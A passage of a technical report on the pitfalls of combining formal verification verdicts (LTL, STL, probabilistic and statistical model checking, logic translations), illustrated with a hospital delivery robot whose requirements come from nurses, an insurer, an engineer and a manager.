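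They prove that a finite run satisfies the original formula exactly when the extended run satisfies the rewritten one. For example, F G docked becomes F(G(docked ∨ end) ∧ ¬end). An engineer who extends the runs but forgets step 3 gets a formula that always fails, because "docked" is false in all the added states.

Some formulas don't need step 3, and an ordinary LTL tool can identify them. De Giacomo and colleagues used NuSMV to check the 18 standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, and 17 passed. The exception is meant to prevent task b from coming immediately after task a. With a strong next, it also prevents a from being the last task, so they recommend a weak next instead. Their printed formula uses "if and only if", which the added states violate, so their one-step example works only if the formula is read as "if a, then next not b". The nurses' rule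 passes the test because the robot is never in the isolation room in an added state.

STL has a related difficulty with short runs. Ahmad and Jeannin (2021), in *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems*, require a run to be at least as long as the formula's time interval. The engineer's formula extends to 600 s, so a trip that ends after 240 s is too short to evaluate. The engineer and the other teams could agree to treat the speed as zero from the end of the trip until 600 s. This extension can't violate a speed limit, but it would violate a minimum speed, so they have to agree on it separately for each requirement.

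### A search that stops at step k

A search of the first 100 one-second steps would miss a robot that is still in the isolation room under a red light at second 160, so it can't serve as a premise of the conjunction rule. An engineer can turn such a result into a proof in several ways. If no trip lasts longer than 600 seconds, a search to step 600 covers everything. If every state that the robot can reach in 101 steps is one that it could already reach in 100 or fewer, the search has already covered every reachable state. The engineer can also use induction, showing that the rule holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The nurses' rule is too weak for this, because a robot inside the room under a green light obeys it and may break it one second later. A stronger condition, which implies the nurses' rule, is that whenever the robot is in the room, the light will stay green for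 at least as many seconds as the robot needs to get out. Each second reduces both numbers by one, so every step preserves the condition if the robot enters only when it is true.

Requirements that something must eventually happen, such as F delivered, behave differently. In a model without a time limit, a 100-step run with no delivery isn't a violation, because the delivery might come at step 130. A tool that treats those 100 steps as the whole run will report a violation anyway. De Giacomo and Vardi recall that theorists often define such "liveness" properties as the ones that no finite run can settle. A real counterexample is a loop in which the robot returns to an earlier state without delivering anything and can repeat the loop forever.

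### Between two samples

The engineer's formula covers every instant of the trip, but a speed sensor produces a list of numbers. Some versions of STL apply only to such lists. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022), for example, defines the logic over signals with one value per time step. Under that definition, the speed limit holds if no number on the list is above 1.5.

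Suppose the sensor takes a sample every 0.1 s, the robot can speed up or slow down by at most 2 m/s², and two consecutive samples are both 1.45 m/s. Between them, the speed can rise to 1.55 m/s in the first 0.05 s and fall back to 1.45 m/s in the next 0.05 s. The list of samples then satisfies the formula even though the robot has exceeded the limit.

We can rule this out by leaving a margin. Let h be the sampling interval, L the highest possible rate of change and m the largest sample. Every instant between two samples is within h/2 of one of them, and in that time the speed can change by at most L · h/2. The speed therefore never exceeds

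m + L · h/2.

If the highest sample is 1.38 m/s, the true maximum is at most 1.38 + 2 × 0.1/2 = 1.48 m/s, so the limit holds at every instant. Establishing a limit c this way requires every sample to be at most c − L · h/2, which is 1.4 m/s here. The example with the two equal samples shows that no margin smaller than L · h/2 is safe without further information.

This leaves only 0.02 m/s to spare, so the conclusion fails if the sensor reads low by more than that. If one sample next to the fastest moment goes missing, the gap there doubles to 0.2 s and the bound rises to 1.58 m/s. The rate limit is also an assumption about the physical robot, and a shove from a passing bed could break it. Sampling once a second would require a margin of 1 m/s, so a model with one-second steps is too coarse to verify the limit for a robot that normally drives at 1 m/s.

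Deadlines checked only at sampled moments need a margin in time. Suppose the robot must report its position within 5 s after every moment, written G F[0,5] report, and a check of samples taken every 0.1 s finds a report within 5 s after each one. An instant just after one sample is almost 0.1 s before the next, whose report may take another 5 s, so the wait could be nearly 5.1 s. Checking the samples against a deadline of 4.9 s fixes this.

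The nurses' rule uses true-or-false labels, which have no rate of change. In a model with one-second steps, the robot could be in the isolation room under a red light for 0.4 s between two states, and the model would miss it. We can catch such violations by widening the labels. At top speed the robot travels 0.75 m in half a second, so the model should count it as "in the room" whenever it is within 0.75 m of the room. The model should also count the light as red from half a second before it turns red until half a second after it stops being red. If the rule is broken at some instant, both widened labels are true at the nearest step, so a proof of the widened rule covers every instant. The 0.75 m depends on the engineer's verdict that the speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s, so the nurses' guarantee now depends on that verdict too.

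An engineer can avoid margins by proving the property directly in continuous time. Ahmad and Jeannin's logic describes the physics with differential equations and can be used to prove STL formulas for all runs of the system. Their running example is a car that has lost traction, whose wheel rotation must fall below a threshold between 1 and 5 seconds after a control program runs. The logic covers only part of STL and doesn't allow one timed operator directly inside another, so it couldn't express the reporting deadline above in that form.

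### How long a step lasts

With one-second steps, the insurer's F≤600 covers the whole trip. If another team rebuilds the model with 0.1-second steps, perhaps to satisfy the engineer, the same formula covers only the first minute.

| Requirement written for 1 s steps | Meaning if left unchanged at 0.1 s | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer: P≤0.01 [F≤600 collision] | Limits collisions in the first 60 s | F≤6000, with collision probabilities per 0.1 s |
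| Engineer: G[0,600] over numbered samples | Limits speed in the first 60 s | G[0,6000] |
| Manager: R≤300 [F ended], reward 1 per step | Mean trip of at most 30 s | Reward of 0.1 per step |
| Nurses: G ¬(isolation ∧ red) | Unchanged, since the formula has no step count | None |

In the model with 0.1 s steps, the chance of a collision in the busy corridor is 0.000002 per step, and 600 steps give 0.0012 instead of the earlier 0.0119. The policy now easily meets the insurer's limit, although nothing about the robot has changed. Correcting the step count without rescaling the probability gives 0.113, almost ten times too high. The manager's mistake is easier to notice than the insurer's, since a formula that requires 30-second trips will probably fail at once, whereas the insurer's mistake turns a "no" into a "yes", which people seldom investigate.

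The parameter method of Rajhans and Krogh can detect this mismatch. Each model has a parameter h for its step length, each requirement that counts steps has a parameter k for the number of steps, and the auxiliary constraint includes k · h = 600. A model with h = 0.1 and a formula with k = 600 then fail the consistency check before anyone combines the verdicts.

### How often people misread the formulas

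These repairs work only if someone notices the mismatch. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk on robot planning. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed. The researchers ran four rounds of surveys over two years. They used the first, with 90 students, mainly to find good questions. The later rounds asked people to translate formulas into English, to translate English into formulas, and to judge whether a given run satisfied a formula.

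Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the surveys to finite runs and collected more than 3,000 answers from five groups. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong, not the share of people who made a mistake.

| Respondents | Runs | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 US students, 2021 | Infinite | 23% | 47% |
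| 29 researchers, 2021 | Infinite | 15% | 28% |
| 11 US students, 2022 | Infinite | 24% | 47% |
| 22 UK students, 2023 | Finite and infinite | 16% | 21% |
| 18 UK students, 2024 | Finite and infinite | 16% | 25% |
| 24 attendees of a finite-run logic symposium and possibly their colleagues, 2023 | Finite and infinite | 20% | 34% |
| 31 US students before any lecture on LTL, 2022 | Infinite | 48% | 66% |
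| 24 students on the same course after a lecture, 2022 | Infinite | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows can't be used to rank them. Many symposium attendees were also in a hurry, with 15 minutes set aside for the survey. Still, every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and stakeholders have to write them.

In the 2022 surveys, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. If the nurses did this, their formula would be ¬(isolation ∧ red), which concerns only the first state of the run. The robot starts in the pharmacy, so every policy would pass. Half of the 57 students also wrongly thought that "x until y" could hold even if y never happened, as did nine of the 11 students in the last round and two of the researchers.

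Respondents in the surveys of finite runs had the confusions described above. When asked to write an infinite-run formula for "green is on in the final state", six wrote F G green. That is correct for a finite run, but an infinite run has no final state, so the right answer was that no such formula exists. In 31 answers, people were wrong about how long a run had to be. Seven of these answers were about a formula in which every red light requires another one two steps later. One respondent wrote that the run needed at least three states, but no finite run with a red light can satisfy the formula.

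In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on STL specifications for a simplified game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a specification and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. People tended to accept specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

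*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples helps. It asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each. Some had to draw three winning paths before they could call a specification valid, or one losing path before they could call it invalid, and software told part of that group whether their paths met the specification. The average score was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. This doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 45%, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing alone would score about 50%. Drawing three winning paths also doesn't prove a specification valid, although one losing path does prove it invalid.

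None of these studies counted how often engineers combine verdicts that assume different ideas of time, and their formulas were much simpler than those in a real project. They do show that a stakeholder may sign off on a formula that doesn't mean what the stakeholder thinks. Greenman and colleagues suggest that tools should report which lengths of run a formula accepts and show example runs. For the hospital, a few test runs would help a lot if each party first marked which ones should pass, and every tool then evaluated the same set. A run with a collision at second 70 would expose a model in which the insurer's 600 steps last only a minute, and a log that ends in a corridor would show the maintenance team how their monitor evaluates G F docked.

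## Mismatches about probability, choice and reward

Teams that agree about time can still mean different things by a verifier's "yes". The nurses' proof covers every run, however unlikely, while the insurer's bound allows a few bad ones. A bound may hold for every way of resolving the choices the model leaves open, or for only one way. The manager's average depends on how many seconds a tool assigns to a trip that never ends.

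### All runs and probability one

Suppose a door that opens with probability 0.9 per try stands between the robot and the ward, and the robot keeps trying without a time limit. The requirement is F delivered.

An LTL checker reports a violation, giving as a counterexample the run in which the door stays shut forever. The model allows that run because any try can fail. A probabilistic checker with the formula P≥1 [F delivered] reports that the requirement holds. The chance that the door is still shut after n tries is 0.1ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the endless run has probability 0. PRISM's manual paraphrases a formula of this kind as "the algorithm eventually terminates successfully with probability 1", and leaving out "with probability 1" in a summary changes the claim.

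If every run in the LTL model delivers, then delivery has probability 1 under every environment strategy, as long as the LTL model includes every run that the probabilistic model can produce. But delivery with probability 1 doesn't imply that every run delivers.

The two verdicts agree on the nurses' rule. If the robot can ever be in the isolation room under a red light, it gets there along some finite path. The probability of that path is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. The rule therefore has probability 1 exactly when no run breaks it. The verdicts also agree on deadlines. "Delivered within k tries" fails in the LTL checker, and its probability, 1 − 0.1ᵏ, is below 1 for every k. The verdicts disagree only on requirements that something must happen eventually, with no deadline.

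An engineer can reconcile the two tools by adding a fairness assumption to the LTL check, for example that a door the robot tries infinitely often opens infinitely often. F delivered then holds on every run that meets the assumption, and the runs that violate it have probability 0, so the proof supports the probability-one claim. A party who wanted delivery on every run has to accept the assumption.

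The probability-one verdict doesn't depend on the figure 0.9. It would be the same for a door that opens once in a thousand tries, but not for one whose lock had seized, because the chance of opening must be above zero. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a coin. The probability of eventually tossing heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 otherwise, and no finite series of tails can show which is the case.

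### Every strategy and some strategy

According to Storm's *Properties* page, the tool checks a bound such as P≤0.01 by making the open choices that maximise the probability, so a "yes" covers every environment strategy, as in the corridor example. That is right when visitors make the choices, but a designer who is still choosing the robot's policy wants to know whether some strategy meets the limit.

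Consider a different robot whose policy is still open, with a choice of two routes at the start of each trip:

| | Collision probability | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.02 | 5 minutes |
| Long route | 0.001 | 12 minutes |
| Limit | 0.01 | 8 minutes |

Two separate queries show that the lowest achievable collision probability is 0.001, well under the insurer's limit, and the lowest achievable average time is 5 minutes, well under the manager's. But the robot achieves the first by always taking the long route and the second by always taking the short one.

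The robot could also mix the routes. If it takes the short one on a share w of its trips, the two limits require

- 0.02w + 0.001(1 − w) ≤ 0.01, so w is at most 0.474;
- 5w + 12(1 − w) ≤ 8, so w is at least 0.571.

No share satisfies both, so no policy does.

The sound way to combine the two requirements is to put them in one query. Multi-objective model checking checks whether a single strategy can meet several limits at once, and *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) is an early paper on it. In Storm's notation the query is `multi(P<=0.01 [F "collision"], R{"time"}<=8 [F "ended"])`, and for this robot the answer is no. On its own, `P<=0.01 [F "collision"]` must hold for every strategy, but inside `multi(…)` it only has to hold for one strategy that also meets the other limit, so copying the formula from one context to the other changes its meaning.

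The query is more useful with one limit left open, because Storm then returns the best value that the other limit permits. With the time limit at 8 minutes, the lowest possible collision probability is 0.0119. With the collision limit at 0.01, the lowest possible average time is about 8.7 minutes. From these values, the insurer and the manager can see how much one of them would have to concede. With both limits open, Storm returns the whole trade-off, called a Pareto curve, which here is the straight line between the two routes.

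A tool can prove that no strategy meets both limits by comparing weighted sums of the two quantities. Suppose the score is 7 times the collision probability plus 0.019 times the minutes. The short route scores 0.14 + 0.095 = 0.235, and the long one scores 0.007 + 0.228 = 0.235, so every mixture of them also scores 0.235. A strategy within both limits would score at most 0.07 + 0.152 = 0.222, so no such strategy exists. Tools for Markov decision processes can already find the lowest weighted score, because that is a problem with a single objective.

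If the manager accepted 9 minutes, any share of short trips from 0.429 to 0.474 would work, although neither route works by itself. The robot would have to choose at random before each trip. An insurer might reasonably object, because each trip by the short route would still have a 0.02 chance of collision. Storm can also compute the trade-off for more restricted classes of strategy, according to *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, the report by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues on QComp 2020, a competition between probabilistic tools.

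If every strategy satisfies the insurer and every strategy satisfies the manager, then every strategy satisfies both. If every strategy satisfies the insurer and at least one satisfies the manager, then that one satisfies both. But if one verifier shows only that some strategy satisfies the insurer, and another only that some strategy satisfies the manager, there may be no strategy that satisfies both. One party may also require certainty where the others accept a probability. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) covers a sure objective combined with several objectives about reaching states.

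When the robot and the environment both have choices, the designer needs a single policy that meets all the limits against every environment strategy. This is a two-player game, and *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, the report on the 2023 competition, describes tool support for such games as being at a very early stage. The hospital's four parties avoid the problem because their policy is fixed and only the environment's choices remain.

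Simulation can hide those choices. Under the PRISM language's rules for Markov chains, a tool settles every open choice uniformly at random. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) use this rule deliberately in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* to turn decision processes into chains for their experiments. If someone did the same to the corridor model, the robot would be equally likely to meet a quiet or a busy corridor each second. The collision rate would average 0.000015 per second, giving a collision probability of 0.0090 over 600 seconds. This would meet the insurer's limit, although the worst-case probability is 0.0119.

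Some simulators are more careful. For example, modes, the statistical checker in the Modest toolset, rejects models with open choices by default, according to the competition report by Budde and colleagues. It can also draw many strategies at random, simulate each, and keep the worst or best result. The highest collision probability found this way is only a lower estimate of the true maximum, so it can show that the insurer's limit is exceeded but not that it holds. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) extends strategy sampling to several objectives.

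### What a trip that never ends is worth

Suppose 1% of trips never finish, perhaps because the robot gets stuck in a lift, and the finished trips take 270 s on average. The expected trip time then depends on the value assigned to the stuck trips.

Under the convention on PRISM's *Reward-based properties* page, the expectation is infinite, as it was for the manager's R≤300 [F delivered]. PRISM's FAQ calls this a design choice, made because a run that never reaches its target usually keeps accumulating reward, as is certainly true of time. The reward section of Storm's page describes the quantity only as the reward obtained up until the target and gives no value for runs that miss it. However, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, who extended Storm, describe infinity as standard in the literature and in tool competitions (*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*,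 2025).

They also consider an alternative in which a run that misses the target keeps whatever it has accumulated. If the clock never stops, this total is also infinite. If the clock counts only powered time and a stuck robot shuts down after 100 s, the expected time is 0.99 × 270 + 0.01 × 100 = 268.3 s.

Other definitions leave out the reward from stuck trips. The partial expected reward, which *Initial Algebra Correspondence under Reachability Conditions* (2025) contrasts with the total one, counts a trip's reward only if the trip reaches the target, so stuck trips add zero to the sum but still count in the average. The conditional expected reward, the subject of *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017), averages over only the trips that reach the target.

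| Convention | What a stuck trip counts as | Expected time | R≤300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM's reachability reward | Infinity | Infinite | Fails |
| Conditional | Excluded | 270 s | Holds |
| Partial | 0 s | 267.3 s | Holds |
| Capped at 600 s, if finished trips never take longer | 600 s | 273.3 s | Holds |

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that infinity and zero are both in use because infinity is the worst possible payoff for a person who minimises costs, and zero is the worst for a person who maximises rewards. Zero is a sensible penalty for a trip that gets stuck if the reward is income from deliveries. If the reward is time, zero makes the stuck trip the fastest of all.

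This can make a worse policy look better. For example, a robot might finish every trip, 90% of them in 250 s and 10% in 450 s, for an average of 270 s. If the robot abandons the slow trips under a new policy, the conditional average falls to 250 s and the partial average to 225 s, but one ward in ten gets no medicine. Under PRISM's convention the average is infinite, which at least makes the problem noticeable.

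The manager's formula for the hospital robot uses "ended" as its target, and every trip ends within 600 seconds, so all these conventions agree. A manager who cares about deliveries could add a separate bound on the probability of delivery and keep the time limit for all trips, however they end. PRISM can also express the capped version as a cumulative reward, written R≤300 [C<=600], which is always finite, if seconds after the trip ends add no reward.

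With open choices, whether the infinity convention applies depends on the strategy. In PRISM, the maximum expected reward is finite exactly when the minimum probability of reaching the target is 1. The manager's bound therefore fails if even one environment strategy traps the robot with positive probability. The minimum expected reward is finite exactly when the maximum probability of reaching the target is 1, so one strategy that reaches it with probability 1 is enough.

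Definitions also differ in whether they count the reward of the target state. PRISM leaves it out, while the formulas of Chatterjee and colleagues include it. If every state has a reward of 1, the second definition makes the same trip count as one second longer. A mean of exactly 300 s then becomes 301 s, which changes the manager's answer from "yes" to "no".

Discounting changes the number much more. Budde and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that machine learning usually multiplies the reward in step i by dⁱ, with d slightly below 1, while verification usually doesn't. With d = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per second, the discounted total is 93.4 for a 270-second trip and 100 for a trip that never ends. No policy can exceed 100, so a limit of 300 on the discounted total holds even for a robot that never leaves the pharmacy.

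Discounting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that one policy always takes 120 s, while another takes 20 s or 300 s with equal chance. The average times are 120 s and 160 s, so the manager prefers the first. The discounted totals are 70.1 and 56.7, so a learner that minimises them prefers the second. Discounting never increases a non-negative reward, so if the undiscounted total is within a limit, the discounted total is too. The converse does not hold, so a discounted total within the limit does not assure the manager that the average time is within it.

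### Carrying a probability over from a simpler model

The conjunction rule can't handle probabilities, so transferring a probability to the reference model requires an abstraction that accounts for how likely the runs are.

The strictest way is to merge only states of the detailed model that behave identically. Two states can share a group only if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group. This grouping relation is a probabilistic bisimulation, and every PCTL formula has the same value in the grouped model as in the detailed one. Storm can merge states this way to shrink a model before checking it.

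Often states that an engineer wants to merge are only similar. The grouped model can then keep their differences as open choices. For an upper bound on collisions, two conditions are enough:

- Every collision state belongs to a group that has the collision label.
- For every state s, the group of s offers an option that moves to each group with the same total probability as s does.

Let xₖ(s) be the probability of a collision within k steps from s, and let yₖ(t) be the maximum probability of such a collision from group t in the simpler model. The claim is that xₖ(s) never exceeds yₖ(t) when group t contains s.

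1. For k = 0, both numbers are 0 or 1, and the first condition ensures that y₀ is 1 wherever x₀ is.
2. For a larger k, xₖ(s) is the weighted average of xₖ₋₁ over the successors of s. By the previous round, none of those values exceeds yₖ₋₁ of its group.
3. The second condition provides an option with exactly that weighted average of the group values. Since yₖ is the maximum over all options, it is at least as large.

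A collision state has the value 1 in both models, so the claim holds there too. If the simpler model satisfies P≤0.01 under every strategy, the detailed model does as well. The same argument works for the manager's expected time if each option adds at least as much time as the state it represents, and if the groups labelled "ended" contain only states in which the trip has ended.

The original model may meet a limit even if the simpler model exceeds it. Suppose the robot spends 200 seconds of a trip in the busy corridor and 400 in the quiet one. Its collision probability is 0.0080, which is within the limit. If the engineer merges the corridors into one group with both rates as options, the maximum collision probability is 0.0119, which exceeds the limit. If the engineer instead gives the group the average of the two rates, no option matches either corridor, so step 3 of the proof fails and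 the result isn't a proven bound on the collision probability.

Engineers can also widen a range of probabilities to cover other errors. Kueffner and colleagues note that a finite decision process can approximate a system with continuous states this way, using a larger set of possible probabilities to cover the approximation error. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (2026) uses interval abstraction for stochastic automata, whose random delays need not fit the Markov assumption. STAMINA, a tool in the 2020 competition, cuts off states that runs rarely reach and returns lower and upper bounds that differ by the probability of reaching those states.

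An approximation that is accurate enough for one party can invalidate another's proof. Suppose a modeller deletes transitions with a total probability of at most one in a billion per step. Over 600 steps, that changes the insurer's figure by at most 0.0000006. But the deleted transitions may include the only path into the isolation room under a red light. The nurses' rule then holds on every run of the reduced model, but this doesn't prove that it holds on every run of the original.

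### Numbers that stop too early

Many tools use value iteration, a repeated calculation, for properties without a step limit. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that the method's estimates approach the true value from one side only, so they don't show how far away it is. Tools stopped when a round changed the values by less than a small fraction, usually one millionth.

Value iteration can stop far from the correct probability. Suppose a parked robot has, in each second, a 0.0000005 chance of being bumped and an equal chance of being switched off. The probability that the bump comes first is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and adds at most 0.0000005 per round. It stops after about 693,000 rounds, when the next change is a millionth of the current value, and returns 0.25.

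According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody had a stopping rule with a guarantee until a few years earlier, even for the probability of reaching a state. Interval iteration, from 2014, provides one by running a second sequence that decreases from 1, so the true value lies between the two. For the parked robot, an error of one millionth takes about 14.5 million rounds. Where a strategy can keep the system in a loop forever, the upper sequence may get stuck, so tools have to treat such loops separately. Optimistic value iteration, from 2020, guesses an upper bound slightly above the lower one and checks whether one more round would lower it for every state. If so, the guess is an upper bound.

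The organisers of QComp 2020 set tools different standards of correctness. Nine tools entered, and the competition used 100 combinations of model and property, with 30 minutes allowed for each. All errors in the table are relative to the true value.

| Standard | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Exact | None from Storm, the only entrant |
| Exact apart from rounding, checked to 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 from mcsta (the Modest toolset's model checker), 3 from Storm, 7 from Storm without its automatic choice of method |
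| Always within 10⁻⁶ | 1, from Storm without the automatic choice |
| Within 5%, with probability 0.95 | 1 each from PRISM, STAMINA and Storm without the automatic choice |
| Within 0.1%, usually | More, as tools switched to methods without guarantees |

An answer that misses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁴ may still be good enough for any insurer, so the second row looks worse than it is. But some models had no reference value, and the organisers note that errors on those models could have gone unnoticed. The third row is the most relevant to the hospital, and it suggests that the repaired algorithms work in practice.

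A sound algorithm can still have an unsound implementation. Chatterjee and colleagues list four sources of error: ordinary bugs, unintentionally unsound algorithms or shortcuts, floating-point rounding, and faults in external libraries. They propose that the tool output a certificate with its answer. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) reports that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. It also presents a formally verified replacement for computing probabilities, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so rounding can't exclude the true value from the interval.

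### Confidence that is lower than stated

A statistical verdict has a stated risk of error, and Budde and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that many tools exceed it. They surveyed the default methods of the tools they knew. Five of eight tools used a sound method to estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs, and two of ten did when the tool itself decided how many runs to simulate.

They also measured the effect on 44 benchmark properties about expected rewards. In each test, they repeated the estimate 5,000 times at a stated confidence of 95% and counted how often the interval contained the reference value. With 1,000 runs per estimate, coverage of the textbook normal interval was below 95% by a statistically significant amount on 10 of the 44 properties. A common method that keeps sampling until the interval is narrow had the same problem on 16, and in the worst case its intervals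 contained the reference value only 72% of the time.

Rare large values cause the worst failures. In one example, the expected reward is 1, but it comes from an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand. Normal-approximation confidence intervals from 500 runs contained the true value only about 39% of the time, because the sample misses the rare outcome with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

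Sound methods need a limit on how large a single result can be. The manager has one, since no trip lasts longer than 600 s. From 1,000 simulated trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 25.8 s at 95% confidence, so a sample average of 270 s supports the 300-second bound and an average of 280 s doesn't. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality instead for a fixed number of runs. It bounds the error in the share of trips below every time limit at once, and its interval for the average is never wider than Hoeffding's.

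With the same 1,000 trips, each of those shares is within 0.043 of its true value. If 93% of simulated trips took at most 400 s, the true share is at least 88.7%. The manager and a ward that wants faster trips could then both draw conclusions from one batch of trips, with a total risk of error of 5%. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) develops bounds of this kind for quantiles and tail risk.

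Without a limit on trip length, simulation can't practically give an upper bound on the average. Budde and colleagues prove that such a bound exists in theory, but for a chain with five states their construction involves a factor of more than 100 million. Their practical method sets the largest few per cent of the sampled totals to zero before averaging, so it gives only a lower bound. A lower bound above 300 s would refute the manager's requirement, but this method can't confirm the requirement, however many runs it uses.

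Confidence also falls when testers repeat an experiment until it succeeds. A batch of 299 clean trips supports the insurer's bound with 95% confidence. Suppose the true collision probability is just above the limit, and after every collision the testers blame a wet floor and start a new batch of 299. Each batch has just under a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of 20 batches is clean is about 64%.

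Kueffner and colleagues found the same error in the research literature. When the transition probabilities of a decision process are unknown, a tool samples runs, computes an interval for each probability, and derives bounds on the answer. If the bounds are too wide, it repeats the cycle with more samples. Most published methods use the full error allowance in every cycle, which invalidates their correctness proofs. Their results may still be correct, because the intervals were often much wider than necessary.

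One repair is to divide the 5% error allowance among the cycles, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid at every sample size simultaneously, so the tool can stop at any time. Their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

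If the insurer and the manager each have 95% confidence in their claims, the confidence that both claims are true is only 90%, because the two risks of error add up in the worst case. Each party could use 97.5% to reach 95% overall. The insurer would then need 368 clean trips instead of 299. The manager's margin from 1,000 trips would grow to 28.1 s, so a sample average of 270 s would still pass, but by less than two seconds.

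Error margins also add up when one approximation is built on another. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* replaces a function that is slow to compute, such as the collision probability for every possible rate of visitors, with a simpler one fitted to sampled points. If simulation estimates each point to within 0.001 and the fitted function is within 0.002 of those estimates, the theorem allows for a total error of 0.003. An insurer with a collision probability limit of 0.01 would need the fitted value to be at most 0.007.

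## Translating requirements into one logic

The hospital's four teams could avoid combining verdicts by writing all four requirements in one logic and giving them to one tool with one model. They would then risk translation errors. If the translated formula differs slightly in meaning from the nurses' original, the tool proves a different rule from the one they wrote.

### What a sound translation preserves

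Goguen and Burstall, in *Institutions*, responded to what they called a "population explosion" among the logics of computer science by defining what all of them have in common. An institution has four parts:

- vocabularies, such as the labels "isolation" and "red";
- the sentences that one can write with each vocabulary;
- the models of each vocabulary, which for LTL can be runs;
- a relation that determines which models satisfy which sentences.

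The parts must meet one condition, that truth doesn't depend on notation. Suppose σ renames or enlarges a vocabulary, σ(φ) is the sentence φ in the new vocabulary, and M′|σ is a model M′ of the new vocabulary with everything outside the old vocabulary removed. Then M′ satisfies σ(φ) exactly when M′|σ satisfies φ. For example, a run that also records the robot's speed obeys the nurses' rule exactly when the same run without the speeds does.

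A translation between two logics has to meet the same condition. It consists of a map α that carries sentences forward into the new logic and a map β that carries models back into the old one, and for every new model M′ and old sentence φ

M′ satisfies α(φ) if and only if β(M′) satisfies φ.

Translating LTL into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", turns each label into a predicate on step numbers. The nurses' rule becomes ∀n ¬(isolation(n) ∧ red(n)). The formula "φ until ψ", evaluated at step n, becomes "there is an m ≥ n such that ψ holds at m and φ holds at every k with n ≤ k < m". The map β takes an assignment of truth values to isolation(0), red(0), isolation(1) and so on, and returns the run with those labels.

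An engineer who translates requirements usually wants to use the new logic's prover. That needs one more condition, which is that every old model is β(M′) for some new model M′. The argument takes three steps:

1. Suppose the prover shows that α(φ) follows from α(Γ), where Γ is a set of assumptions in the old logic. Take any old model M that satisfies Γ.
2. By the extra condition, M = β(M′) for some M′. Since M satisfies Γ, M′ satisfies α(Γ), and therefore also α(φ).
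3. By the translation condition, M satisfies φ. So φ follows from Γ in the old logic.

Goguen and Burstall prove this result for a mirror-image kind of map between institutions. Without the extra condition, the prover can derive false statements. Suppose its models include only runs that eventually repeat one state forever. Then no model satisfies the rule that the courier must keep alternating between pharmacy and ward, so every statement follows from that rule, including that the courier never visits the ward.

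A different problem arises when the prover's axioms describe the new models too weakly. The usual first-order axioms for an ordered list of steps allow extra steps that come after all the ordinary ones. The prover therefore can't conclude that a condition holds at every step from the facts that it holds at the start and each step preserves it. Induction proofs such as the one for the nurses' strengthened rule then fail, although anything the prover does prove is true of real runs. The engineer can add the induction principle as an axiom.

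Mossakowski, Diaconescu and Tarlecki (2009), in *What is a Logic Translation?*, distinguish these cases by looking only at which sentences follow from which. A translation α in their basic sense guarantees that if φ follows from Γ, then α(φ) follows from α(Γ). A conservative translation also guarantees the converse. The basic sense is too weak for verification because a map that turns every sentence into "true" satisfies it, and the translated requirement then always has a proof. An engineer needs the converse to trust a borrowed prover. In this report's terms, a one-way translation is useful for a "yes" only if the translated requirement implies the original.

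Borrowing can go further than reusing a prover. When a logic has no proof theory, *May I Borrow Your Logic?* (Cerioli and Meseguer, 1996) shows how to construct one by transporting the proof theory of another logic along a map that may connect only the two logics' models.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, proof-oriented logicians have criticised the approach for starting from models and satisfaction. Satisfaction in the original definition is also either true or false, so it can't have the engineer's margin of 0.08 m/s as its value. Goguen and Burstall mention a proposal by Mayoh to allow other values.

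### A tool built on a graph of logics

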